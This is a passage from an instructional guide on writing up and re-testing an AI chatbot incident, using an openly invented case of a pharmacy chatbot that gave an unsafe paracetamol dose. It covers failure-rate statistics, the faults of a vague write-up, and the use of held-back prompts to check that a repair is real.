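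A 50% threshold helps a company decide which reports to handle first, but it would be a poor test of whether a fault is serious. The pharmacy's incident prompt failed 7.0% of the time, far below that threshold.

### The finding for the pharmacy

The investigator could write up the invented case as follows. The rates are the ones she measured, but the model version, dates, grading figures and leaflet test are invented for this write-up.

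> On August 12, the chain's website chatbot told a customer that an adult could take 6 grams of paracetamol in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams. She took 6 grams a day for three days and needed hospital treatment. According to the log, the chatbot had retrieved an outdated leaflet just before it answered. From September 7 to 18, investigators tested a preserved copy of the chatbot, with the model (version 3.2), system prompt, settings, filters and leaflets of August 12. An answer failed if an adult who followed it exactly could take more than 4 grams in 24 hours. Investigators had fixed this definition and the prompts on September 4. Two pharmacists graded every answer, and a third decided any on which they disagreed, which happened with 14 of the 2,500 answers in the main test (kappa 0.92). The customer's exact question failed in 35 of 500 runs, or 7.0% (95% interval 5.1% to 9.6%, Wilson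 method). In a separate test, it failed in 160 of 200 runs with the outdated leaflet supplied and in 2 of 200 with it removed. Forty rewordings, with equal weights and 50 runs each, failed in 60 of 2,000 runs, or 3.0%, and six of them produced 46 of the failures. The 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.4% allows for differences between rewordings, so it applies to similar questions from other customers. The version that the chain used until April failed in 12 of 2,000 runs of the same rewordings, or 0.6%, a difference of 2.4 percentage points (1.2 to 3.8). The old model with the new leaflet library failed in 2.8% of runs, and the new model with the old library in 0.7%. The chain logs about 20,000 such questions a year, so at a failure rate of 3.0%, about 600 customers a year would get a dangerous answer (320 to 1,080). The tests covered only single questions about paracetamol for adults, not other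 medicines, doses for children or longer conversations. The probable cause of the wrong answer was the chatbot's use of an outdated leaflet from the new library, which had raised its failure rate on such questions from 0.6% to about 3%. The incident resulted from the chain's decision to install the library without checking the leaflets or testing the chatbot's answers about doses. The chain should warn everyone who has asked the chatbot about paracetamol since April, and should keep it offline until a repaired version passes a test on questions that its engineers have not seen in advance.

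Another team with the snapshot could repeat the work in paragraphs 3 to 6 and get similar numbers. Paragraph 9 is the investigator's judgment, and the chain can dispute it without disputing the counts. A press release should lead with "about 3 in 100" rather than 7%, because most readers want to know what would happen to someone who asks in their own words.

### A bad version

Someone in a hurry might have written this instead:

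> Our tests confirmed that the AI has a 7% error rate, far above the industry average. The cause was a hallucination. The company has since updated the system, and 100 repeat tests produced no errors, so the chatbot is now safe.

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "the AI" | Readers can't tell which version, settings or leaflets the investigators tested, or when |
| "7%" | This is the rate for one question that had already failed, with no runs or interval, and it looks like a rate for the whole chatbot |
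| "error" | Without a definition, nobody knows whether an answer that gives 6 grams and a warning counts |
| "industry average" | Nobody ran other chatbots on these prompts |
| "hallucination" | This is a general name for false output from an AI model, and it hides the outdated leaflet that the chain could have removed |
| "100 repeat tests" | No failures in 100 runs rules out only rates above about 3%, which was the rate before the update |
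| "safe" | Nobody set a limit in advance or tried new questions |

The numbers are all accurate, but a reader would still believe that the fault was mysterious and that the company had fixed it.

### Testing the repair

The investigator should always re-run the original prompts after a repair. If the chatbot still fails on them, the repair hasn't worked, and the chain learns this with little effort. Success is much weaker evidence that the repair worked, especially if the engineers had seen the prompts.

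Suppose she wrote 80 rewordings at the start, published 40 picked at random and kept the other 40 private. The chain's engineers can then try two repairs, one that adds a stored answer for each published wording and one that corrects the leaflet library.

| Version | Failure rate on 40 published rewordings | Failure rate on 40 held-back rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Stored answers | 0% | 3.1% |
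| Corrected library | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The useless repair does better on the published rewordings. The chain's engineers could make a similar repair without being dishonest. An engineer who reads the 60 failures and adjusts the system prompt until they disappear may fit the chatbot to those 40 sentences without realizing it.

The logs are a good source of held-back prompts because they contain 20,000 real questions a year. The chain can read them all, but it doesn't know which ones the investigator will draw. If its engineers made the chatbot answer all 20,000 correctly, they would have fixed it as far as customers are concerned.

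For a limit of 1%, she could draw 630 questions and allow up to two failures. A version that fails 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time. But if the chain can submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. She should therefore draw new questions for every attempt and agree on a maximum number of attempts beforehand. She also shouldn't tell the chain which questions failed until she has finished using them, because they would no longer be held back.

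The chain may fairly complain that it can't check a test it hasn't seen. The investigator can give the regulator a sealed, dated copy of the questions before the test, then publish the questions, answers and grades afterwards.

Some repairs reduce the harm a failure does without making the model fail less often. After the 787 fires, Boeing enclosed the battery in steel and added a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The pharmacy could similarly add a simple program that blocks any answer allowing more than 4 grams. The re-test should then count only dangerous answers that reach the customer, and the investigator should report how often the program blocked an answer.

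Once the chatbot is back online, the chain needs a way to learn of failures that the tests missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A customer who notices that the chatbot's answer doesn't match the packet should be able to report it from the chat window, and the chain should save the full input the model had received before that answer.
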